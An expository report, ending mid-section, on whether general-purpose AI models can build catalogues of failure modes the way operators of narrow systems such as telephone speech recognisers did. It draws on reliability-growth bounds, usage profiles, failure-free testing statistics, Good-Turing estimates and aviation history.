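# Field Knowledge of Failure Modes in Narrow AI Systems, and Whether General-Purpose Models Can Build It

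## What a catalogue of failure modes is and how narrow and general systems differ

A catalogue of failure modes lists the ways a system fails, what triggers each failure, how often it happens and what people do about it. Engineers have kept such records for weapons and other complex machines since the mid-twentieth century. Companies that run an artificial intelligence (AI) system for a single job, such as transcribing speech or detecting fraudulent card payments, built up their own records through years of use. The catalogue is the written part of field knowledge, which is everything operators learn about a system's failures from real use, including the skill of applying that knowledge.

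Many organisations now use general-purpose models, which attempt almost any task a user can describe in words. It is an open question whether anyone can build a comparable catalogue for such a model.

### Failure modes, hazards and conditions of use

In 1989 the telephone laboratory Bell-Northern Research began installing a small system to handle collect calls, which the person who answers pays for. A recorded voice announced the call and asked that person to say "yes" to accept the charges or "no" to refuse them. The system's speech recogniser had a vocabulary of those two words and a few synonyms. *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* (Wilpon, 1994) reports that the system automated about 95% of the calls that were candidates for speech recognition.

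A failure mode is a recognisable way in which a system goes wrong. Electropedia, the international electrical vocabulary, defines it as the "manner in which failure occurs" and gives the examples of a valve that does not open and a software timer that runs out too early. The collect-call machine has several failure modes. It can return "yes" when the person said "no", or the reverse. It can also find no match for an answer any human would understand, or mistake a voice on a television for a reply. These failures have different causes and consequences, so a single figure for all errors is of little use to someone who wants to fix them.

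*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Many failure modes are hardly hazards. If a speech recogniser misses "yes, please" and the caller has to wait for a human operator, the caller loses a few seconds. Someone could die if the same recogniser missed a "yes" in the same way on an emergency line that asks whether anyone is injured.

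A system's usage profile is the mix of inputs and situations it meets, and how often each occurs. It can differ a good deal from what designers expect. *Collection and Analysis of Data from Real Users* (Spitz, 1991) reports on a trial at the American telephone company NYNEX, which offered directory assistance callers an automatic connection for an extra charge. The callers did not know they were part of an experiment, and the researchers collected 3,394 replies. When a human operator made the offer, only about 9% of the people who accepted it said a plain "yes". The rest said "yes, please", "sure" or something else. A recording of the operator's question raised the share to about 48%. The designers could change the usage profile further by rewording the recording. Asking for "yes" or "no" raised the share to 85%, and telling callers to say "yes" or hang up raised it to 92%.

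They had less control over rare inputs. In a companion trial that asked callers which city they wanted, Spitz's group collected almost 27,000 replies but had fewer than ten examples of some city names. A recogniser could fail on one of those names for a long time before anyone noticed a pattern.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it to work in. The term comes from driving automation, and the standard definition, reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), covers restrictions of weather, place and time of day as well as features of the road. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, describes a car whose cameras work poorly when bright sunlight strikes them at an angle. The maker should include the lighting conditions in the domain and show that the car drives safely within it, detects when the conditions no longer hold,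 and then reaches a safe state or hands control to the driver. For the collect-call machine, the domain might be a reply in English, over an ordinary line, just after the question.

The usage profile describes what the system actually encounters in use, whether or not the maker planned for it. Where the profile falls outside the design domain, operators should expect failures. Hawkins also recommends that makers use operating experience to refine the domain. For example, if a sensor turns out to be sensitive to a certain light, the domain should describe lighting in more detail.

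### What one entry holds and where people keep it

Reliability engineers in the late 1950s developed a procedure called failure mode and effects analysis, which sets out most of what a catalogue entry needs. In the version NASA gives for software, analysts identify every potential failure mode, judge its worst potential consequences, and work out how to detect it and what would compensate for it. They then look for a correction, consider what else the correction would change, and record the problems they could not correct. Analysts can do all this at a desk before anyone uses the system. Real use reveals failure modes nobody thought of and lets analysts measure how often each one occurs.

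The telephone trials supply enough to fill in an entry for a line that asks a yes-or-no question.

| Part of the entry | The "yes, please" failure |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The caller accepts with a polite phrase in place of a bare "yes" |
| Symptom | The recogniser finds no match in its vocabulary, or returns the wrong word |
| Frequency | 16% of acceptances with a recording of the operator's question; 3% when the recording asks for "yes" or "no" (Spitz) |
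| Consequence | An operator must take over, or the machine refuses something that the caller wanted |
| Countermeasure | Ask explicitly for "yes" or "no"; add synonyms; use a recogniser that can pick a key word out of a phrase |

The trigger corresponds to the *failure cause*, which Electropedia (2024) defines as the "set of circumstances that leads to failure". A failure cause can originate at any stage from specification to maintenance. Here it lies in the specification, because the designers assumed that people would say only the words on the list. AT&T's engineers found the same wrong assumption in analysing their 1985 trials of a system that asked callers what type of call they wanted. About 20% of the utterances contained something besides the command word, from background noise to whole phrases. In 1990 the company developed a recogniser that could spot key words in running speech,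 and Wilpon reports that about 95% of the candidate calls in later field trials went through automatically.

Few organisations keep such entries in one file. Some end up in manuals as design rules. Avaya's *Spoken input for yes/no questions* (2006), a page from a telephone-equipment maker's guide, advises designers to ask callers for "yes" or "no" rather than a number that stands for either, because callers then make fewer mistakes. The same company's *Yes/no questions with barge-in (WholeWord speech recognition)* (2002) recommends that the recording pause for 1.5 seconds between the question and the list of permitted answers. A designer can follow both rules without having seen the failures they prevent.

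Other entries are regression tests, which are fixed sets of old inputs with known right answers. Engineers rerun them after each change to check that nothing has broken. The speech research centre CSLU collected yes-or-no answers from many telephone surveys and transcribed each one. This collection would suit a regression test, with the transcriptions as the right answers, though CSLU expected a few mistakes in them because it had used a speech recogniser to produce some.

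Engineers also build their knowledge into thresholds. A recogniser typically attaches a confidence score to each guess, and engineers who have compared past scores with past errors can choose the score below which the machine should ask again. Similarly, to set an alarm on the share of calls passed to a human, somebody has to learn what share is normal.

Staff training contains another part of the catalogue, and ISO/IEC list training and supervision among the measures that reduce risk. They rank information for users last, after designs that remove the hazard and after guards, because people may not follow it. Contracts can also require a catalogue. According to IEEE's *Failure Modes*, American military programmes of the 1950s and 1960s required contractors to list all the failure modes they anticipated in a weapons system.

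### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and products

A narrow system is an AI system built and evaluated for one defined task. Developers usually define the task, collect examples that people have labelled with the correct output, and train the system to reduce the difference between its output and the label (Relins and Birks, 2026, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*). The collect-call recogniser and a program that scores card payments for fraud are both narrow systems.

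Developers first train a general-purpose model on a very large and varied body of text, images or other data, with no particular task in mind. The model learns patterns from this data, and developers then refine it with further training, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The model can then summarise a document, write computer code or translate a letter. An organisation gives it a new task by writing an instruction, and the developer may never have tested the model on that task. The border between narrow and general systems is not sharp. The report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to several different tasks.

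A catalogue also has to record whether each failure belongs to a model or to the product built on it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product (they say "system") that combines several models with a chat window, filters for harmful content, web access and links to other software. A filter that blocks a harmless question is a fault of the product, while a tendency to make up facts belongs to the model and may appear in every other product that uses it. If a company changes the model but keeps the product's name, some old entries may no longer apply.

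The telephone line shows why the word "narrow" can be hard to apply. If the company replaced its two-word recogniser with a general-purpose model and kept the recorded question, Relins and Birks would call the new line general-purpose, since in their view "the distinction must follow the model, not the wrapper". But the line would still do one job, and anyone could still check whether it had mistaken a "yes" for a "no".

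### Why a fixed task makes errors countable

To measure the collect-call machine's error rate, a person listens to recordings of the replies, writes down whether each one meant yes or no, and compares the list with the machine's output. Two listeners will nearly always agree. The error rate is the number of mismatches divided by the number of replies. Because each mismatch comes from a particular call, the engineers can sort them by type of reply, line quality or group of callers.

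Sorting also shows how the error rate depends on the usage profile. If a share $p_i$ of the inputs belongs to type $i$, and the system gets a fraction $e_i$ of that type wrong, its overall error rate is

$$E = \sum_i p_i e_i$$

A recogniser might fail on 2% of plain "yes" answers and on half of all other acceptances (both figures are invented). In Spitz's trial, 48% of the people who accepted after hearing the recording of the operator's question said a plain "yes", so the recogniser's error rate on acceptances would be 0.48 × 2% + 0.52 × 50%, or about 27%. With the recording that asked for "yes" or "no", the same recogniser's error rate would be about 9%. An error rate without a usage profile is therefore a poor guide to how a system will perform elsewhere.

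*Experience with speech recognition in automating telephone operator functions* (Yashchin and Ortel, 1991) reports on a NYNEX service that asked callers which number they had dialled. Of 1,636 recordings, 54% held only a string of digits, 14% held other speech as well, and 32% held no speech. On the recordings that held only digits, the recogniser got 85% of single digits right but only 49% of whole strings. If errors in the digits of a seven-digit number were independent, about 32% of the strings would be right (0.85^7). The higher figure suggests that errors were concentrated in certain calls. An engineer who found out what those calls had in common could add a new entry to the catalogue.

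Many of the tasks people give general-purpose models have no answer key of this kind. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a summary of a witness statement is good, and a summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. But when a general-purpose model answers yes-or-no questions, it is as easy to score as the old recogniser. Whether there is an agreed right answer therefore depends on the task, and the large number of tasks is a separate difficulty.

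The number of settings in which a system is used matters when cataloguing failures from many operators. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) presents a public database of harmful AI failures, modelled partly on aviation accident records. McGregor noted that aviation accidents share a well-defined operating context, whereas people can apply AI in any context, so the database's designers had to leave room for kinds of failure they could not foresee.

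### The claim

This report examines the claim that people who operated narrow AI systems learned over years of use how those systems fail, and used that knowledge to build checks that made the systems safer. According to the same claim, a general-purpose model takes on so many tasks that nobody can gain comparable knowledge of it. Relins and Birks argue for a version of this claim about policing.

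"Safer" here follows the ISO/IEC definition of safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. ISO/IEC reject the everyday idea that a safe thing protects people from all hazards, and limit the protection to "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". Safety therefore depends on the catalogue, because operators can hardly plan for a hazard that nobody has noticed. A collect-call machine that cannot handle one candidate call in twenty may be safe if its operators know which calls those are and a human picks them up. Relins and Birks themselves cite the record of narrow AI in criminal justice as proof that a narrow task does not guarantee safety.

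The two halves of the claim need different evidence, and either could be true without the other. One half, that field knowledge made narrow systems safer, is about what caused past improvements. The systems might have improved mainly because engineers got better components and more data. Field knowledge can only have helped where operators noticed and corrected failures, usage and design stayed stable, and fixing one problem did not cause another.

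General-purpose models are used far more than any collect-call service ever was. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week in early 2026. They also hold that tests before release cannot anticipate every future failure mode, so much of the catalogue has to be filled in through use. But that use is spread over an enormous range of tasks, so generality threatens knowledge of failure modes only if the number of distinct failure modes grows faster than the experience available to find them.

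## The mathematics of learning from use

Reliability engineers were modelling how programs improve with use long before general-purpose AI models existed. They usually count faults, which are defects that make a program fail on certain inputs. In the simplest case, each fault causes one failure mode. As people use the program, failures reveal faults and engineers remove them. The faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first, so most of those left after long use rarely cause failures.

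*A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) uses this reasoning to derive an upper limit on a program's average failure rate. The limit depends only on how many faults the program had at the start and how much people have used it since. Engineers can estimate the number of faults, and the limit holds even though they cannot measure how often an undiscovered fault will cause a failure.

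### A limit on the failure rate

Suppose a program has a single fault, which makes it fail with probability $p$ on each use, and engineers remove the fault as soon as it causes a failure. For the fault to cause a failure just after $T$ uses, it must have stayed hidden through all of them, which has probability $(1-p)^T$. The program must then fail on the next use, which has probability $p$. The chance of both is

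$$p(1-p)^T$$

If $p$ is large, someone has almost certainly found the fault already. If $p$ is tiny, the fault is probably still there but hardly ever matters. The worst case lies in between. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $1-p = Tp$, so the worst value is $p = 1/(T+1)$. Putting this back into the expression gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{T}{T+1}\right)^{T+1} < \frac{1}{eT}$$

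where $e$ is about 2.718. The inequality holds because the bracketed term with its exponent climbs towards $1/e$ as $T$ grows and never reaches it. With 1,000 uses, for example, the limit is about 0.00037, and no value of $p$ can exceed it:

| Failure probability per use | Chance that the fault survives 1,000 uses | Chance that it survives and then causes a failure on the next use |
|---|---|---|
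| 1 in 10 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 0.00004 | 0.0000004 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.00037 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.00009 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.00001 |

If the program starts with $N$ faults, the worst that can happen is that they never cause a failure on the same use, so that their probabilities add up. The chance of failure on the next use is then below

$$\frac{N}{eT}$$

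In an example with invented numbers, a program that began with 100 faults and has had a million uses should fail on fewer than about one in 27,000 uses. After ten million uses, the limit is ten times lower.

This is a limit on the average over many such programs, and an unlucky one can do worse. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) gives the example of a fault with a failure rate of $4/T$, which has about a 2% chance of surviving $T$ uses. The few programs that still have the fault by then will fail at about eleven times the one-fault limit. With many faults, the proportion that survives varies less. Of 100 faults that each cause a failure once in a million uses, about 37 would survive the first million, give or take five.

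For most programs the limit is too pessimistic, because it assumes every fault has the most damaging failure rate possible at that moment. The failure rates of real faults vary enormously. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derive a less pessimistic limit by assuming failure rates vary in roughly this way.

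Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), tested the limit using a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor and has 12 known faults. He switched on one fault at a time, measured how often it caused a failure, and calculated how the program's failure rate would have fallen if engineers had removed each fault on its first failure. With three different mixes of inputs, the calculated rate always stayed below $12/(eT)$. The test used measured failure rates but hypothetical repairs, and several of the model's assumptions are about repairs.

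### The conditions for learning from use

The derivation assumes that someone notices every failure and fixes its cause at once, that the usage profile is stable, and that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged. The design must also stay the same apart from the repairs, since a new version may contain faults that earlier use could not have revealed. Learning from use depends on these conditions, so an operator who wants to rely on $N/(eT)$ has to check each of them.

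Bishop and Bloomfield worked out what happens when people are slow to notice. If a fault causes on average $d$ failures before anyone corrects it, the limit becomes

$$\frac{Nd}{eT}$$

A program whose users report one failure in ten therefore needs ten times as much use to reach the same limit. This matters for general-purpose models because someone who asks for a summary to avoid reading a long document may never notice what it left out. If users catch one such omission in fifty, the developer learns no more from a million summaries than from 20,000 in which users catch every omission.

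The assumption about repairs is also shaky. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most models of software reliability treat fixes as perfect or average out the ones that make the software worse, although there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do. They cite evidence that some large systems stop improving after a long history of fixes, because the next fix is as likely to make the system worse as better. They think developers can gain confidence in a fix only by running the program for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by it. The problem is harder for developers who correct a fault in an AI model by retraining it, because retraining can change the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the fault.

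Small violations may not matter much in the long run. According to Bishop, faulty repairs and fluctuations in use produce a saw-tooth pattern of failure rates, but the limit should still hold over periods longer than the fluctuations. He compares the limit with field data from a commercial teleswitch, a remotely operated switch. Its reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use, and Bishop suggests that the product may have moved from field trials to full operation at that point.

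Learning slows down even when all the conditions hold. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures recorded during tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The engineers had already removed the faults that were easy to find, and each further repair made less difference.

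### Many tasks and the same amount of use

Suppose the program in the example is more general, so that its million uses are spread over 1,000 tasks, each with 100 faults of its own. Each task then gets only 1,000 uses, and its limit is $100/(e \times 1{,}000)$, or about 0.04. The program may now fail on as many as one use in 27. Calculating the limit for all the tasks together gives the same answer, since there are now 100,000 faults and a million uses.

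But tasks may share faults. A model that invents a court case in a legal letter may invent a book in a school essay for the same reason. If all 1,000 tasks have the same 100 faults, every use of any task is a chance to find them, and the limit goes back to 0.00004. The limit is also 0.00004 if the faults are separate but total use rises a thousandfold, because each task then has a million uses of its own.

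| Tasks and faults (invented figures) | Distinct faults | Total uses | Limit on failures per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 100 | 1 million | 0.00004 |
| 1,000 tasks with 100 separate faults each | 100,000 | 1 million | 0.04 |
| 1,000 tasks with the same 100 faults | 100 | 1 million | 0.00004 |
| 1,000 tasks with 90 shared faults and 10 separate ones each | 10,090 | 1 million | 0.004 |
| 1,000 tasks with 100 separate faults each | 100,000 | 1 billion | 0.00004 |

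The limit depends on the ratio of distinct faults to uses. A system can take on twice as many tasks without losing reliability if people also use it twice as much. But if distinct faults increase in proportion to use, because users keep finding new things to do with the system, the limit never falls. This ratio decides the central question about general-purpose models, and it cannot be derived mathematically because it depends on how many failure modes the tasks share.

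Partial sharing helps less than one might expect. In the fourth row of the table, 90% of each task's faults are shared, but the limit is still about a hundred times worse than for a single task. This is because the ten separate faults per task add up to 10,000 across all the tasks, compared with only 90 shared faults.

The other side of the ratio is use, and the leading AI systems get a great deal of it. If 700 million people used one unchanging system once a week, it would be used about 36 billion times a year. Under the model's assumptions, it could start with almost ten million faults and still end the year failing on fewer than one use in 10,000. In reality, people use several systems, and companies keep changing them. Slow detection would cut the number of faults the system could start with much further. If a typical fault caused 1,000 failures before anyone recognised and corrected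 it, that number would be only about 10,000. For popular tasks, then, a shortage of noticed failures seems a more likely obstacle than a shortage of use.

The limit can be much higher for rare tasks, and an average over all uses hides this. If a task has 100 faults of its own, the limit is about 0.0004 after 100,000 uses of that task, but about 0.37 after 100 uses. People who rely on a general-purpose model for an unusual task benefit from everyone else's experience only to the extent that its faults are shared with other tasks. This is serious if a mistake in the unusual task could injure someone.

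### When the usage profile changes

Experience gathered under one usage profile may count for little under another. Bishop's 2002 paper gives a way to calculate how much. He divides a program into segments of code and assumes that each fault sits in one segment, that every line is equally likely to contain a fault, and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its segment runs. If a segment runs twice as often after the change, the limit for any fault in it doubles. For the whole program, the limit grows by the factor

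$$S = \sum_j \frac{L_j}{L}\cdot\frac{q'_j}{q_j}$$

Here $L_j$ is the length of segment $j$, $L$ is the length of the program, and $q_j$ and $q'_j$ are the number of times the segment runs per use before and after the change.

His simplest example is a program with a ten-line opening segment that always runs, followed by one of two ten-line branches. Engineers test the program with 99% of uses going down branch A and 1% down branch B, and then people start to use the branches equally.

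| Segment | Runs per use in testing | Runs per use afterwards | Change in the limit for its faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1 | 1 | none |
| Branch A | 0.99 | 0.5 | falls by half |
| Branch B | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 times worse |

The average over the three segments is 17.2, so the limit for the program is about 17 times worse than before. In the reverse case, where engineers test the branches equally and 99% of later uses go down branch A, the limit nearly doubles for faults in A and falls almost to zero for faults in B, so the average stays the same. Bishop calls a test profile "fair" if it has this property, though he doubts that engineers can achieve perfect fairness with realistic programs.

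In the reactor program, the effect could be much larger. When Bishop tested the program on inputs clustered around the middle of their range and then assumed inputs clustered at the extremes, the limit rose by a factor of about 346. The code that handles extreme values had hardly run during the tests. When he tested on inputs spread evenly over the range, the worst change in inputs he tried raised the limit by only about a fifth. On this program and one other with known faults, the calculated failure rates stayed within the rescaled limits.

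The prompts that Spitz's group tested on callers illustrate how easily a usage profile can shift. If a telephone company had spent years removing faults from its recogniser while a recording told callers to say "yes" or hang up, and had then switched to the operator's friendlier question, the recogniser would have received acceptances other than a plain "yes" more than six times as often, with no change in the software.

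Bishop's formula would divide by zero for code that never ran in testing, so he assumes that a fault there could cause a failure every time the code runs. A task that nobody has yet tried on a general-purpose model is much like this untested code, unless its faults also affect tasks that people have tried. If engineers keep correcting faults and the new profile stays stable, Bishop expects the limit to fall back eventually to $N/(eT)$.

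### What failure-free use can prove

For some systems, nobody can wait for failures and learn from them. The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor has to work the first time, so assessors ask how long it must run without failure before they can trust it. Engineers call each occasion when such a system has to act a "demand".

A system that fails on one demand in 1,000 has a probability of $0.999^n$ of handling $n$ demands without failure. After about 4,600 demands, this probability drops to 1%. If a system passes that many, an assessor can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give the exact number as 4,602. They assume that the testers recognise every failure and that the test demands occur with the same probabilities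 as in real operation.

Claiming a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many demands without a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate that a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands requires 46,000 failure-free demands at 99% confidence, or 30,000 at 95%. For software that runs continuously, a claim of less than one failure in 100 million hours requires 460 million failure-free hours at 99% confidence. The same arithmetic applies to the number of miles a car must drive to show that it is safe.

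British regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s with the computer-based protection system of the Sizewell B reactor. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues report that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler, hardware-based backup system. Engineers later tested the software on 5,000 simulated demands, and the results supported the weaker claim.

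These calculations again depend on the usage profile. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, consider a system that passes 3,000 tests divided among five classes of demand, with only six tests in the rarest class. If that class makes up about 10% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the upper bound on the failure probability becomes 40 times higher. Another 300 tests of the rare class would have limited the increase to a little over twofold. If nobody knows how common any class will be, each class needs enough tests to support the claim on its own. At 4,600 tests per task, a system with 1,000 tasks would need 4.6 million tests, all without a failure.

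Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future mix of inputs must be identical to the past one, not just similar. They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The combination never occurs in the operating records, but if it occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail each time, even if its use is otherwise the same. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

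Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that the calculations treat the outcomes of successive demands as independent, even though there are often good reasons to expect that one failure makes another more likely. They cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the result.

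Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper asks what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should conclude from a period of perfect operation. If the program has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, they calculate that the probability of its running for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and about a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Regulators required some aircraft systems to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer relying on testing alone would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before expecting even odds of another billion.

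Many copies in use can together supply such totals, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that some very reliable products have proved themselves this way, but they argue that nobody could have known beforehand how reliable those products would be. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they stood by the basic message but objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit. The limit varies with the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical by then, so the doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the testers could recognise every failure.

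### Carrying evidence over to a new setting or product

Operators usually have records from earlier use, and discarding years of them because conditions have changed a little would be wasteful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much old evidence is worth in a new environment. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer.

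They use conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian methods start from an opinion expressed as probabilities and update it as evidence comes in. In the conservative version, assessors state only the few opinions they can defend. The method then searches every complete set of opinions consistent with those few and reports the result for the least favourable set.

The assessors in the example want to show that the car fails in fewer than one driving scenario in 1,000. They start out 80% confident that it fails in at most one in 10,000, in either season. They are also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. On these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones.

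Old evidence thus counts for roughly an eighth as much as new evidence in this case, and its benefit levels off as more accumulates. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessors' guaranteed confidence is 84% without winter evidence and 90% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. The one-eighth ratio comes from a worked example with chosen starting opinions, and it would change with other opinions. The car itself stays the same throughout, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so the result does not apply to a model that its developer has retrained.

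A new product is harder to assess because it has no record of use. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian model that combines disparate evidence for the quantitative assessment of system dependability*, ask how much the good records of earlier, similar products should count. They call products similar if an observer has no reason to expect one to be more reliable than another, even though their actual failure rates will differ.

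In their main example, three earlier products have each handled ten million demands without a failure. Under most of the starting assumptions they tried, the chance that a fourth product would do the same was about 75%. In one typical case, it had been 6% before the observer learned of the earlier products' records. If the observer instead knew only that the fourth product had itself handled ten million demands without a failure, the chance that it would handle another ten million without one was 96%. Adding the other products' records raised this to 99%.

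Littlewood and Wright describe the help from earlier products as modest. The rise from 6% to 75% still leaves a one-in-four chance of failure, even after 30 million demands without a failure, which is far too high for a safety-critical system. The chance stays this high because three products are a small sample of what the developer's methods produce, however long each has run. A company that replaces one AI model with its successor has a similar problem if it wants to rely on the old model's record.

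### How complete is a catalogue?

The limit $N/(eT)$ requires an estimate of how many faults a system had at the start, which is hard to make for a general-purpose model. A method from the 1940s estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a type nobody has seen before, without needing that starting number. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre.

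The Good-Turing estimate is simple to calculate. Someone sorts $n$ incidents by type and counts the types that have occurred exactly once. If there are $s$ of these, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is

$$\frac{s}{n}$$

The reason lies in the same expression that led to Bishop and Bloomfield's limit. Suppose type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all incidents. The probability that it occurs exactly once in $n$ incidents is $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all types and dividing by $n$ gives the average value of $s/n$:

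$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

Each term is the probability that a type is absent from the first $n-1$ incidents and appears in the $n$th. Bishop and Bloomfield bound such a sum from above by assuming the worst case for every fault, whereas the Good-Turing method estimates it from the records.

Suppose the operators of a narrow system have recorded 200 incidents of 12 types, four of which have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 4/200, or 2%, so the catalogue covers about 98% of incidents. Suppose the operators of a general-purpose model have also recorded 200 incidents, but of 90 types, 60 of which have occurred only once. Their estimate is 60/200, or 30%, so their catalogue covers only about 70% of incidents, even though it is much longer.

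These figures are rough because there are so few incidents. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of the estimate is at most about $0.62/n$, so the typical error for 200 incidents is up to five or six percentage points. The true figure for the narrow system could therefore be several times 2%, though the contrast between the two systems would remain.

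Software researchers borrowed the method from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. He argued that testers can use the rare behaviours they have found to learn about those they have not, and the resulting estimates performed well on six widely used programs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that a fuzzer's inputs may differ greatly from what people do. They apply the estimate to user reports, so that common failures count for more than rare ones.

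They tested it on a simulated program with 20 equally common defects. After 25 reports, the estimated chance of meeting an undiscovered defect averaged 29%, compared with a true figure of 28%. After 50 reports, both were about 8%, and after 100 both were below 1%. The estimate is an upper bound, as their title calls it, only on average. With 25 reports, it fell below the true figure in almost half of the simulated runs.

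The estimate requires records that count every occurrence of each type of failure. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using a list with a single entry per defect, since every defect would then seem to have occurred once. A similar problem arises if engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, because no type can then occur twice. Operators who want to use the estimate therefore have to keep counting the triggers of a known failure mode after they have fixed it. For example, they would count every "yes, please" that a collect-call machine now handles correctly.

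Logs also have to record the kind of failure in each incident. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether a self-driving car needs to intervene. They found that assessors can make dangerously optimistic claims, even when they try to be cautious, if the logs record that the software failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger.

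The estimate also depends on how finely analysts divide incidents into types. In the example of the general-purpose model, they could sort the 60 one-off failures into five broad groups, such as "made-up fact". Every type would then have occurred more than once, and the estimate would fall from 30% to zero, even though nobody had learned anything new about what triggers the failures. A broad group makes sense only if one countermeasure works for every failure in it.

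## Jetliners, Concorde and nuclear reactors compared

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires each safety-critical system on a new airliner to average at least a billion flight hours between failures. No test can run that long, and the FAA has to decide whether the aircraft meets this requirement before it carries passengers. In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist John Downer (2017) argues that tests and models cannot establish such reliability, although airliners appear to achieve it. He attributes their apparent reliability to decades of learning from use, and compares ordinary airliners with Concorde and with nuclear reactors. This is the strongest historical account of how field knowledge can make a machine extremely reliable.

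In theory, engineers get round the problem by testing parts separately and multiplying the results. If each of two identical parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But this figure is too low if one event can make both parts fail. A flock of birds can hit two engines at once, and an engine that explodes can damage the rest of the aircraft. The tests are also open to doubt. To find out whether an engine can survive bird strikes, testers fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, but experts still disagree about which birds to use, how many and at what speed.

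Downer's claim that the service records of most modern airliners have confirmed the FAA's predictions is only roughly right, because the records can test an airliner's systems only as a group. Confirming the FAA's figure for a single system at 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion failure-free hours. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 1.97 billion flight hours since 1959 for large commercial jets built outside the former Soviet Union and China.

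Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004) allows a rough test of this kind. It lists 186 hull losses between 1994 and 2003, mostly aircraft damaged beyond economic repair. Investigators had established the main cause of 136, and in 19 cases it was the aircraft itself. Jets flew roughly 340 million hours in those years, or about 18 million for each of the 19 losses. That would match the FAA's figure if an airliner had about 55 systems whose failure could each destroy it.

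### How airliners became reliable

According to Downer, regulators in practice judge a new airliner by how earlier ones performed. They satisfy themselves that the changes will not make things worse, and expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable. This requires a long service record and a close resemblance between the old and new aircraft. To improve on the old record, manufacturers also have to investigate failures and change the design to prevent them from recurring. The historian Edward Constant called this "recursive practice".

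Two Comets, early British jet airliners, broke up in flight in the first four months of 1954. Downer (2010) recounts in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that the first fell into the sea and investigators could not work out why. After the second, the authorities halted flights, and investigators recovered the wreckage. They found that stress had built up at the corners of the square windows and cracked the metal. Pressure tests had missed this because they did not reproduce some important conditions. Airliners have had oval windows ever since.

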